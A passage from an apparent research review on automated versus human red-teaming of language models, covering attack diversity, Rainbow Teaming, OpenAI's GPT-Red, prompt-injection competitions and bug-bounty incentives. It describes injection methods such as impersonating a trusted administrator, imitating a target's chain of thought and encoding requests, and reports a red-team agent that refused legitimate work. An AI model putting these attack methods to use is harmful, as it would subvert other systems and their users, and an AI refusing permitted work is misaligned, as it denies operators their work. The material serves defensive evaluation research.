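The researchers measured how different the attacks were using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. They removed the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, because otherwise the same trick applied to burglary and to fraud would look like two different strategies.

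The table gives results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo. Success is the share of attacks that a general moderation model marked as producing an unsafe reply. Higher diversity scores mean the attacks were less alike.

| Generator | Success | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no further training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded mainly for success | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
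| Also rewarded for the set goal and similarity to the example | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Also rewarded for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method recovered much of the stylistic variety with a fairly small drop in success. But the generator had mostly learned to provoke any unsafe reply, regardless of the assigned goal. Only about 3% of its attacks succeeded on the goal-specific tests. The result for prompt injections is cleaner because the goal-specific tests were the only measure of success. There, the full method succeeded 35% of the time with a style diversity of 0.62, while the generator without further training succeeded 2% of the time with a style diversity of 0.78.

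The diversity scores also need some caution, because two emails can use very different words and still rely on the same idea. Beutel and colleagues found that attacks from a competing method looked fairly similar to a human reader even though they scored as varied.

### Keeping the best attack in each cell

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, protect variety by storing attacks in a grid. One side lists ten categories of risk, such as fraud, and the other lists ten styles of attack, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds one attack, and every round tries to improve one of them:

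1. The program picks a stored attack at random and chooses a cell to improve, favouring cells whose current attacks are weak.
2. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the chosen cell's category and style.
3. The target replies to the new attack.
4. A judge compares this reply with the one that the cell's current attack produced, and the more effective attack stays.

Each attack is compared only with others in its cell, so a strategy that works 30% of the time can be kept even if another cell has one that works 90% of the time. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored attacks worked on each of two small Llama models. A version that wrote new attacks from scratch did worse, which suggests that an attack from one cell is often a useful starting point for another.

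The same attack can still fill several cells with minor changes, so Samvelyan and colleagues reject rewrites too similar to the original. Without this filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but the attacks became much more alike.

A grid ensures variety only along the dimensions its designers chose. Suppose the company builds a grid for the office assistant, with 20 private files on one side and ten pretexts on the other. The generator could fill all 200 cells without writing in Welsh, because language isn't a dimension. A Welsh email might turn up by chance, but it would be kept only if it did better than the English email in its cell. Adding a third dimension of five languages, including Welsh, would solve this and increase the grid to 1,000 cells, but someone would have to think of it. Calendar invitations would need another new dimension and a generator that can send them.

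Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are fixed in advance and suggest discovering new ones automatically. Fixed categories also limit claims of complete coverage. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports full coverage of six threat categories, but its definition requires only one sufficiently serious finding in each, so a category with fifty weaknesses could count as covered after the generator had found one of them.

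### Training against many defenders

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a varied set of defending models so that it wouldn't rely on a few strategies. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, it often ended up using only a narrow class of strategies, because one strategy that beat that defender could earn the full reward. They then used many defenders that resisted different kinds of attack. No single strategy worked on all of them, so the attacker could earn more by probing each for its particular weakness. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them.

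Updating the defenders during training also encourages the attacker to vary its attacks. Once a defender learns to resist a strategy, the attacker is no longer rewarded for using it, and its success rate falls until it finds another. Wallace and colleagues report that attackers trained against fixed defenders were more prone to mode collapse and did worse against unfamiliar models.

This method produces only as much variety as the attacker needs to beat the defenders. If all nine defenders share a weakness, the attacker can exploit it against all of them, and training puts little pressure on it to find other weaknesses until a defender learns to resist. Wallace and colleagues describe the finished GPT-Red's attacks as strongly diverse, but they base this on reading the attacks and give no diversity score.

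### What the rules leave out

Even a generator with perfectly varied attacks would miss strategies outside its threat model. GPT-Red may edit only one tool response or a set of unprivileged files, and the training system usually sets the exact location. It therefore cannot split an instruction between an email and a search result, or change how the search tool works, however much computing power OpenAI adds.

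These restrictions exclude some realistic attacks along with the unrealistic ones. For example, someone who can send an email and publish a web page could try the two-part attack.

The limits come from the exercise more than from the model, and people can change them. In another test, people chose three goals for GPT-Red and built a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red the simulation and a description of the agent. GPT-Red achieved all three goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, by adding false information that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

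Gautam and colleagues measured how much a generator gains from having more available actions. They gave three versions of their coding agent the same nine starting techniques and ran each against GPT-4.1 for 30 rounds. The first version could adjust only numerical settings, such as how often to use each technique. The second could also add techniques, written as instructions to a language model. The third could rewrite the whole attack program, but not the scoring. Over the last 13 rounds, their average success rates per attempt were 46%, 64% and 79%, respectively.

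The advantage of rewriting the program was smaller in each version's best round, where the three versions reached 55%, 83% and 85%. Adding techniques was enough to produce a very successful round, but the agent that could rewrite everything stayed successful for longer. Gautam and colleagues tested only one target in this comparison, so the gaps may differ for other targets.

### Generators that refuse

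Some generators refuse to write attacks that the exercise allows. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (May 2026) describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that plans and runs attacks. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who helped develop it, said the agent sometimes refused legitimate work because its underlying model treated the operator's goal as harmful. The most heavily safety-trained models refuse requests about sensitive subjects such as self-harm and chemical or nuclear weapons, where a missed failure could be especially serious.

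In one case study, Dreadnode avoided the problem of generators refusing to write attacks by using a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI as both generator and judge. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes the study, which tested Meta's Llama Scout on 68 goals involving harmful content and bias. The paper doesn't give a refusal rate, so it's hard to tell how often generators refuse.

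A generator's refusals can also make a target look safer than it is. Suppose a generator has 100 goals, refuses to attack 20 of them and succeeds on 40 of the rest. Counting the refusals as failed attacks gives a success rate of 40%. Leaving them out gives 50%, but that figure covers only the 80 goals the generator attempted. The red team should list the other 20 separately as untested.

A team that controls its generator's training can work around refusals. Beutel and colleagues started from a model without safety training because they expected that a safety-trained one might refuse. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* shows that a safety-trained model can also become a good attacker. The researchers trained a small safety-trained model, giving the lowest reward to any output that contained no usable attack, which would normally include a refusal. A failed attack earned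 slightly more, and a successful one earned the most. The trained model was a more effective attacker than the original. A team that rents a model and can't retrain it may have to find one that refuses less.

### Systems that search for new strategies

GPT-Red is strong evidence that a generator can do more than reword familiar attacks. Early in training, it wrote simple commands to ignore previous instructions. Later, it produced text that imitated the target's *chain of thought*, the steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers. The target treated the instructions planted in that text as its own reasoning and carried them out.

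Wallace and colleagues say this class of attack was "independently novel" when it was discovered, and note that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) discovered it concurrently in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Ye and colleagues explain the attack by showing that models identify who wrote a text by its style, even when a label gives the true source. Their version succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models that had almost never failed in the baseline tests.

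The claim of novelty is difficult to check from outside, because GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, whose training data could have included related ideas. But the discovery was clearly useful. In a test of this kind of attack, GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of attempts, while GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%. The attack fitted within the text that GPT-Red was allowed to edit, so training could make this improbable strategy common. The two-part attack through an email and a search result remained unavailable to GPT-Red.

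Other systems make strategies an explicit part of the search. *Genesis* (2025) attacks web agents. After each attempt, a model summarises the principle behind the attack and adds it to a library as a description or code. Later attempts reuse and modify these entries. *TreeTeaming* (2026) attacks models that process both images and text, and organises its strategies as a tree. In each round, a model either works on an existing strategy or adds a new one, creating a new category if none fits. Unlike a grid, the tree isn't limited to a fixed list of categories, but the same model decides whether an idea is different enough to need its own. *Learning to Coordinate* (2026) describes other systems that search for executable attack programs or redesign the whole testing system.

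Gautam and colleagues' coding agent also made progress after its starting techniques stalled. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, those techniques succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time. The agent then added two more, one that encodes the request and one that places it after many harmless examples. These two accounted for 97% of the successful attacks in that run, which cost about $75 in model fees and needed no human labels.

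It's less clear that the agent invented anything. Anil and colleagues had described an attack related to the second technique in 2024, and the agent's instructions included a list of techniques and hints for attacking well-defended models. Choosing and adapting a known idea is still valuable if it finds a weakness the red team would have missed. The agent's novelty score can't establish that an attack is new, because it compares the attack's wording only with attacks from the previous three rounds. A strategy that disappears for four rounds can count as new when it returns.

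### Do people escape these limits?

People have the same kinds of limits. A human red-teamer who follows an email-only threat model can't send a calendar invitation either. People also can't practically find some attacks that are easy for a program, such as the character strings that GCG finds using the target's internal gradients.

Human attacks can be repetitive too. Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers overlooked some strategies, and a few kept filling in the same template, much like mode collapse. People can also avoid distressing subjects or fail to recognise a successful attack.

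People can't compensate by writing more attacks either. Someone who writes 100 a day would need about 82 years to write three million. But a person doesn't have to find a strategy by random sampling. An employee who knows that the assistant reads calendar invitations can infer that an attack could be hidden in one. A model with the assistant's documentation might make the same inference.

People have more freedom than attack generators to change the exercise. An employee can ask why the test covers only email and persuade the company to include invitations. A generator that only writes emails can't act on that idea, even if its underlying model could suggest it when asked to review the threat model. Someone at the company would still have to approve the change, give the generator a way to send invitations and check that the judge can handle them.

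Adding people to an automated exercise helps most if they miss different strategies than the generator does. Suppose the people and the generator each miss 30% of the strategies that would work. Together they will miss only 9% if their misses are independent, but 30% if they miss the same ones. Some overlap is likely, because language models learn largely from human writing. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider, but estimating how often this happens requires testing people and GPT-Red on the same targets.

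## Do people still find attacks that automated attackers miss?

People can add to an automated red-teaming exercise by finding attacks that the automated attacker misses, even if it succeeds more often than they do. Most published comparisons report only success rates, which don't show whether people found such attacks. People did far better than automated attacks in a 2024 study and far worse than GPT-Red in OpenAI's test of July 2026. Automated attackers improved a great deal in between, but the tests also differed in many other ways, including what people could do and how the researchers counted their successes.

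### One message against a whole conversation

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared Scale's experienced red-teamers with six automated attacks. It tested four defences, each on the same small model, Llama 3 8B, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each red-teamer had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first got only part of a harmful answer, a second started from scratch, and if a reviewer rejected a claimed success, another red-teamer could try. GPT-4o then checked the jailbreaks the reviewers had approved.

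The table shows the share of requests on which each attacker succeeded. The automated results for CYGNET, a closed model, come from an earlier paper by its developers, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

| Defence | People | Best automated attack | All six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
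| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

People broke RR on only about half of the requests, and the six automated attacks together broke DERTA on more than two thirds. Li and colleagues therefore oversimplify slightly when they summarise the results as a human success rate above 70% against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated attack.

The gap is still large, but people could send the target several messages, while each automated attack had to succeed with one. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one message. If all of those had failed under a one-message limit, the average human success rate across the four defences would have fallen from 71% to about 6%. The combined automated attacks succeeded more often than that against three of the four defences.

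If the red-teamers had been limited to one message, as the automated attacks were, their success rate would have been between 6% and 71%. It could have been higher than 6% because people who used several turns might also have succeeded with a different, single message. The experiment can't narrow that range without also testing people limited to one message, or automated attacks that can use several. Li and colleagues suggest both for future work. They left out Crescendo, an automated attack that uses several turns, because its code wasn't available at the time.

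The human and automated tests also differed in other ways. People could choose among three temperature settings, and two of the automated attacks could use the target's internal parameters, which people couldn't see. Human red-teaming also cost orders of magnitude more, and Li and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that people are superior.

The study does show that automated results poorly predicted how well a defence would withstand people. CYGNET looked safer than RR under automated attack, but people broke CYGNET more often. A company choosing between them by automated scores could easily have picked the one that was weaker against a patient human user. Automated attacks also had more trouble than people with some kinds of request, such as harassment and bullying.

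A smaller experiment tested *machine unlearning*, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. People recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 biosecurity questions, twice the 25.6% that six automated attacks recovered between them. But these red-teamers had no time limit and spent 240 hours, an average of more than five hours per question. Few companies would pay for that much work on every question, though a determined attacker with one goal might well spend longer.

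### People with scripts and people without

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) found that automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. The data came from Crucible, a public site where the security firm Dreadnode sets challenges such as extracting a secret from a protected model. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges.

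Those percentages are shares of pairs of one user and one challenge, so solving a challenge on the 600th attempt counts the same as solving it on the first. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. Users automated at least some of their work in 347 of about 6,600 pairs, or 5.2%. The paper sometimes calls this figure a share of users or of attacks, but the numbers fit a share of pairs.

"Automated" here means that a person wrote a program to send attacks. In 187 of the 347 pairs, the same person also attacked by hand. These mixed approaches succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones. The study therefore compares people who used scripts with people who didn't, and provides little evidence of how well a generator would do on its own.

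Users also chose their own methods. People who write attack scripts probably know more about security than the average visitor and care more about solving the challenge. Mulla and colleagues' classification of sessions adds to this problem. They labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and began by labelling those with ten or fewer as manual, so a visitor who tried three prompts and left would usually count as a manual failure. The median user made only 18 attempts, and 41% of users never solved anything.

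Users' choice of which challenges to automate could have distorted the comparison in the other direction. Mulla and colleagues point out that users are more likely to automate hard challenges, because a puzzle they can solve in two minutes isn't worth writing a program for. About 22 of 26 users automated the challenge called "popcorn", compared with about 1 in 92 for "pieceofcake", which 95% of users solved. If most automation went into hard challenges, the raw percentages would understate automation's advantage.

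As a rough check, weighting each challenge's published manual success rate by the number of people who automated that challenge gives an average of about 48%, almost the same as the original 47.6%. The mix of challenges therefore widens or narrows the gap very little. The remaining explanations are the skill of the people who automated, their persistence, and the effect of automation itself, and these data can't separate the three.

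Automation clearly allowed more attempts. One session succeeded only after 613 failures, which few people would have the patience to go through by hand. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. But the automated average can't be right, because 868 sessions of that length would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the whole dataset.

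The best evidence for automation comes from two challenges, "popcorn" and "deeptweak". Nobody solved either by hand alone, while about half of the people who automated succeeded. But only about 21 people tried them without automation, so this is weak evidence that people can't solve them by hand.

### Five hundred people and one search

Nasr and colleagues tested this more directly by running a search attack and a human competition on some of the same scenarios. More than 500 people took part in the competition. Each challenge paired a user's task with an attacker's task, both from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents working with email, calendars and travel bookings. Contestants had to write a prompt injection that made the agent carry out the attacker's task. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. First prize was $8,000, and the shortest working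 attack on each challenge won $200.

The comparison covers 29 scenarios, each combining a pair of tasks with a particular model and defence. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded. The search attack, with up to 800 queries to the target, succeeded in 20 (69%). In the other nine, someone found an attack that the search missed.

This is the most direct evidence in any of these studies that people find attacks that automated attackers miss, but it depends heavily on pooling the contestants' results. If 500 people each have an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. A scenario in which 99% of the contestants fail would almost certainly still count as a human success.

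Not everyone tried every scenario, but even 100 people with a 1% chance each would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The search had only one run per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues say its results varied a lot between runs. If a single run had a 10% chance of success on one of the nine scenarios the search missed, 30 independent runs would have a 96% chance of at least one success. The search may never be able to find attacks for those nine scenarios, or the misses may mostly be bad luck.

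The results for individuals are much closer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search. The search beat the other two people, who were probably still better than the average contestant, since attempting all 29 takes some dedication.

Other differences make the comparison hard to interpret. People needed fewer queries as a group, but a person may think for several minutes before sending one. When the search attacked a prompt-injection detector, it received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, while the contestants worked with limited feedback. The contestants could also spend hours on one scenario and a few minutes on another, while the search had the same limit for each scenario.

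A human success rate per submission can mislead because it partly depends on who took part and what they had learned by then. One defence in the competition, Spotlighting, marks which parts of a prompt the model should trust. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with this defence and 28.8% without it. The defence may have backfired, but stronger contestants may also have attempted the defended version, or people may have reused attacks they had already perfected on the undefended one.

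The choice of scenarios may also matter. Nasr and colleagues report a human success rate of 0.0% against GPT-5 on one travel task, both with and without a defence. A few successes among many submissions could round down to zero, or this task may not be among the 29 scenarios in the comparison. If it isn't, people's perfect score depends partly on which scenarios the comparison included.

### GPT-Red and the average contestant

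The human results in OpenAI's comparison come from another competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. An attack had to make an agent do something harmful, such as hiding an urgent email from its user, and in most scenarios the agent's reply also had to show no sign of this. Contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

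They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates are much higher if we count the scenarios in which anyone succeeded. At least one person broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), the lowest share for any model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on OpenAI's own copy of this competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. They report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. They had trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5. Before that training, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human average when it wrote a single attack with no chance to test it, and did much better when it could try attacks on the target first.

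It's not obvious what the 13% measures, but it is probably an average over individual contestants, or over a selection of their attacks. It can't be the share of scenarios in which at least one contestant succeeded, because that share was at least 35% for every model in the original competition. It also isn't the success rate per attempt, which never exceeded 8.5%. Counting a scenario as a success if any contestant succeeded would raise the human figure to at least 35% and cut GPT-Red's lead from 71 percentage points to 49 or less.

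The method of counting favours the winning side both here and in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues. Their competition favoured the humans, because hundreds of people counted as one attacker while the automated search had a single run. This comparison favours GPT-Red, which could refine each attack against the target before submitting it, while the human score appears to be an average.

An average makes human attackers look worse, especially in an open competition. The 50 most active of the 464 contestants were responsible for about 88% of the activity, so if the 13% is an average over everyone who took part, it mostly describes people who made a few attempts and left. Dziemian and colleagues also hid the models' names, let contestants switch between models at will, and added GPT-5.1 only partway through. GPT-Red had a single target and had trained against a range of OpenAI's earlier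 models. The scenarios were new to it, but the target may have responded in many of the same ways as those earlier models.

Even allowing for these problems, GPT-Red is a much better attacker than the average contestant. It is still unknown whether it is better than the best 50 contestants, or than all 464 working separately. OpenAI ran the test using its own attacker, target and copy of the competition, so an outside replication would be valuable.

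The published rates also don't show whether people succeeded in any of the 16% of scenarios where GPT-Red failed. Even if they didn't, people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider, as Wallace and colleagues caution. The scenarios couldn't test this because each one fixed the goal and the place where the attack had to go, so a contestant who noticed, for example, that the agent also read calendar invitations would have earned nothing for it.

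The competition casts some doubt on the claim that GPT-Red discovered attacks that imitate the target's chain of thought. Contestants used the same class of attack in nearly 14,000 attempts in late 2025, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. It's unclear who thought of it first. OpenAI has also claimed that an automated attacker it trained to test its Atlas browser can discover novel prompt injections, but attacks that are new to a developer may already be familiar to contestants.

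### Why old human attacks are a weak test

A company can save money by running attacks from an old competition against its latest model instead of holding a new competition. This can check whether known weaknesses have returned, but it doesn't show how well the model would resist people devising new attacks.

GPT-5.6, for example, resisted every human-written attack from the competition, but Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red still succeeded just under 4% of the time when it wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario. The human-written attacks were fixed, but their writers could have read GPT-5.6's refusals, guessed what had given the attacks away and tried something else. The test didn't give them that chance, so we don't know whether they would have succeeded.

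Old attacks are also less useful for testing a new model if they were written for weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on every model. None of the attacks that had originally broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. The collection contains 344 attacks that originally broke Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that originally broke Claude Opus 4.5, so most of it tests whether a new model is stronger than the weak ones.

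Across the whole collection, 2.5% of the attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But when people could adapt to it, they broke it in 35% of scenarios. The first figure is a share of attacks and the second is a share of scenarios, but someone who saw only the first would probably underestimate what a group of motivated people could do.

Chance also affects the results of a replay. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, the attacks often failed. Running each attack several times would help show whether the developer has fixed the weakness or the attack works only occasionally.

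### What a fair comparison needs

To learn whether its staff find attacks that its generator misses, the company should have both attack the same version of the office assistant, with the same goals, threat model and success criterion. The judge, whether a person or a program, shouldn't know who wrote each attack. None of the comparisons above met all of these conditions.

**Equal cost or time.** Counting attempts won't do, since a generator can make hundreds while a person is thinking about one. Imagine that half an hour of a red-teamer's time costs $50 and gives a 20% chance of getting any given file. A run of the generator costs $5 and has a 60% chance on 15 of the 20 files, but no chance on the other five. If different people and different runs succeed independently, the expected share of files obtained is:

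| Spending per file | People | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | Too little for one session | 45% |
| $50 | 20% | 75% |
| $1,000 | 99% | 75% |

The generator does much better than people at $50 per file, but people do better at $1,000. The generator is cheap and effective on most files, but it has a blind spot that more runs can't fix. People have no such blind spot in this example, though they are expensive and individually unreliable. A comparison at a single budget wouldn't show this, so the company should report results at several.

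The company also has to decide which costs to include. If it already owns the generator, it needs only the running cost to decide how to use it. If it is deciding whether to build one, it also needs to count the cost of training, which is very large for a model like GPT-Red. The cost of human red-teamers includes recruiting and training them.

The average tester's results are useful to a company that will hire ordinary testers, but a company worried about a skilled attacker needs to know what the best people can do. Testers should all get the same files, or files assigned at random, so that nobody looks good by choosing the easy ones.

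Picking the top scorer after the event exaggerates how good that person is. If 500 equally skilled people each had a 50% chance of success in each of 29 scenarios, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would succeed in 22 or more by luck. The company can avoid this by choosing its best people on one set of files and measuring them on another. It should do the same with the generator if it tries several settings and keeps the best.

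Pooling is fine if the company does it for both the people and the generator. It can compare ten people with ten runs of the generator, or with however many runs cost the same as hiring ten people.

**People and the generator should get the same feedback.** If either can see a detector's confidence score or hold a conversation with the target, both should be able to. Some differences will remain, because people can't use thousands of token probabilities and a generator can't ask a colleague for ideas. The Crucible results suggest including a third group, made up of people who can also use scripts and models, since many skilled attackers already work this way.

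Counting distinct strategies is useful because a success rate rewards an attacker who finds one good trick and repeats it. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, one contestant wrote a template and submitted it with small changes. Their collection includes 63 nearly identical attacks from this template, covering 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. The template was an impressive discovery, but it counts as only one strategy. Automated attackers also repeat similar attacks because of mode collapse.

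Dziemian and colleagues show one way to count strategies. A language model described the strategies in each submission, and a program grouped similar descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters. Another model merged the clusters into a short list, which the researchers checked by hand and finalized at 27 strategies. The results show that people also favour some strategies over others. Only about 0.6% of attempts relied on switching languages, so the Welsh email that the office assistant's generator rarely produces might not have occurred to many contestants either.

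To compare human and automated attackers, the company should build its list of attack categories from both groups' attacks. A list based on only one group's attacks could force the other group's new ideas into old categories. Someone should also read the successful attacks that don't fit any category well, because those are the most likely to be new.

The company can then record, for each file and each strategy, whether only people, only the generator, both or neither succeeded. In the example with the $50 sessions, this record would show the five files that only people can obtain, even though the generator has the higher success rate at that budget. If the generator succeeded everywhere people did, the company would have a good reason to spend less on human attackers for this kind of test.

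That conclusion would apply only to attacks that the threat model allows. To test whether people are better than models at noticing what the exercise leaves out, the company would need an open round in which both study the assistant and propose new goals and points of entry. The company would then build tests for the plausible ones. None of the comparisons described here included such a round.

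## How are new strategies drawn from people and passed to a generator?

An open round of testing needs people who know things the generator's designers don't. The company then has to put these testers' findings into a form the generator can use, which takes more work than saving the successful emails.

### Whom to recruit

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI chooses outside testers. Staff first list the areas that worry them and ask what could go wrong in each, for whom, and who would cause it. They then recruit testers suited to those areas. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they were misinformation and bias. The outside testers can then add areas that the staff hadn't considered.

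**Security specialists** look at the whole system, including the parts that aren't AI. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a Microsoft test of a video-processing application that used an outdated software component. A malicious video file could exploit that component to reach the company's internal resources, a vulnerability that a generator that only writes prompts would not have found.

**Subject experts** know which requests would be dangerous and whether an answer is any good. The Scale red-teamers who tried to recover biosecurity knowledge from an "unlearned" model had no technical background in the subject and found it hard to write a successful jailbreak in the usual 30 minutes. Li and colleagues suspect that attackers may need such a background, but didn't test any who had one.

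The case for using **speakers of other languages** is mixed. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English after safety training in English only, and the safe behaviour carried over surprisingly well. All four languages have plenty of text online, so the result may not hold for languages with less, such as Welsh. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that what counts as harmful differs between cultures, which a translated English test won't capture.

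**Ordinary users** reveal failures that nobody was trying to cause. While testing GPT-4o's speech features, OpenAI's red-teamers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice. Microsoft's team has played users in distress, such as someone who has lost a relative, to see how a chatbot responds. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful output is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker works to get it.

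Both companies also make broader claims about human creativity. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the human element "crucial", and OpenAI wrote in 2024 that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. These views deserve some weight because they come from experienced practitioners, including a Microsoft team that had run more than 80 operations. But neither company reports a test comparing how people and a generator find new strategies under the same conditions, and both accounts predate GPT-Red.

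The same caution applies to the External Red Team Alliance, which Microsoft launched in July 2026. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the company has given unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists in particular languages, regions and technical fields. One lab, at the University of Washington, received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*). Microsoft says that outside expertise is "in many cases" essential, but it hasn't yet published any findings from the alliance. The specialist network is more likely than the labs to supply new strategies, because the labs' gifts are unrestricted and don't require them to produce attacks.

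### Ways of asking for strategies

*Open exploration* gives testers a system and few instructions. Ahmad and colleagues recommend it for finding new risks, and credit it with exposing gaps in DALL-E 3's safeguards around misinformation and self-harm. But testers may spend days on issues that the company already knows about or doesn't care about. The interface also matters, since a normal chat window encourages people to explore, while a data-labelling tool steers them toward fixed tasks.

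*Assigned goals* avoid that by naming the harm in advance, which also makes results easier to compare, but testers may then ignore everything else. Feffer and colleagues used a model as the attacker and varied how precisely its instructions named the harm. Attempts succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad area, 16.1% with a narrower one and 17.3% with a specific harm. The differences are small, and the pattern varied by subject. For physical harm and loss of autonomy, success fell as the instructions became more precise, while for psychological harm the most specific instructions did best. No people took part, so this is only weak evidence about how people would respond. It seems safer to accept Feffer and colleagues' more general point that an exercise can't show that a system is free of harms its instructions never mentioned.

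*Competitions* attract many people at once, and *bug bounties* stay open for longer. Both depend heavily on what they pay for.

*Mining* collects strategies that people have already used. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) is an early and unusually large example. Its researchers started from two public collections of chatbot conversations, whose users had received no instructions to attack anything, and worked as follows:

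1. They took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged as harmful.
2. They sent the prompts to a model with light safety training and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful reply.
3. They read about 200 of these by hand and named 35 tactics.
4. GPT-4 went through all the prompts, separated each underlying request from the tactics around it, and labelled both known tactics and apparently new ones.
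5. A program grouped tactics with similar definitions, which reduced about 105,000 labels to 5,688 clusters.

The researchers then had a model combine randomly chosen tactics into new attacks. Against GPT-4, these attacks succeeded on 79.9% of harmful requests, compared with 78.6% for PAIR, an automated method that rewrites an attack after each failure. The difference was much larger when the researchers measured how often each method found several different successful attacks on the same request. In 30 tries, the success rates for finding one to five such attacks averaged 60.1% for the combined tactics and 44.9% for PAIR.

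The tactics from real users seem to have increased the variety of attacks more than their success. But the comparison is imperfect because the two methods also differ in how they build attacks, and attacks counted as different if their wording was dissimilar enough. The mining also left out long conversations and anything the moderation tool missed, which may well include the cleverest attacks.

### What the payment rewards

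Suppose the company pays testers $100 for each of 20 private files they get the office assistant to send out. One tester finds a template that works on every file. Changing the file name takes five minutes, so the tester earns $1,900 from the other 19 files in about an hour and a half, and the company learns almost nothing from them. The tester would then earn nothing for finding a second strategy, because no files are left to claim.

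Suppose instead that the company pays $1,000 for each distinct strategy and nothing for repeats. The template earns the tester $1,000 once. If another day's work has a 30% chance of producing a new strategy, that day is worth $300 on average, so the tester has a reason to keep looking. A generator can make the other 19 versions of the template for a few cents each.

The security contest Build It, Break It, Fix It, in which some teams wrote software and others attacked it, used a version of this rule. According to *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016), if *N* teams found the same defect, each received *P*/*N* of its *P* points. If the prize were $1,000 instead of points, a strategy found by ten testers would earn each of them $100, while one found by a single tester would earn the full amount. A tester who could easily find the common strategy would do better, on average, by spending the time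 on a rare one with more than a 10% chance of success. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019) adds that splitting the points also discourages two teams from sharing a bug so that both can submit it.

This rule is harder to apply to AI. In ordinary software, two attacks usually count as the same if they exploit the same faulty code. With a language model, someone has to decide whether two emails share an idea, and testers have a financial reason to present one idea as three. The company should publish its definition of "distinct" beforehand. It should also record duplicates, even if it pays little for them, because real attackers will probably find a strategy that ten people found separately.

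Testers respond to money. In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its software bug bounty, by up to 200% for the most serious bugs. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that the change redirected experienced researchers and attracted strong new ones. But testers pursue whatever is rewarded, which may not be novelty. Microsoft (2025) offered a 50% bonus for critical flaws and certain high-impact scenarios, which directs effort toward severe flaws, including ones that may already be familiar. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, contestants could "steal" the $200 prize on a challenge by finding a shorter successful prompt. This rule rewards shortening someone else's attack at least as much as finding a new one.

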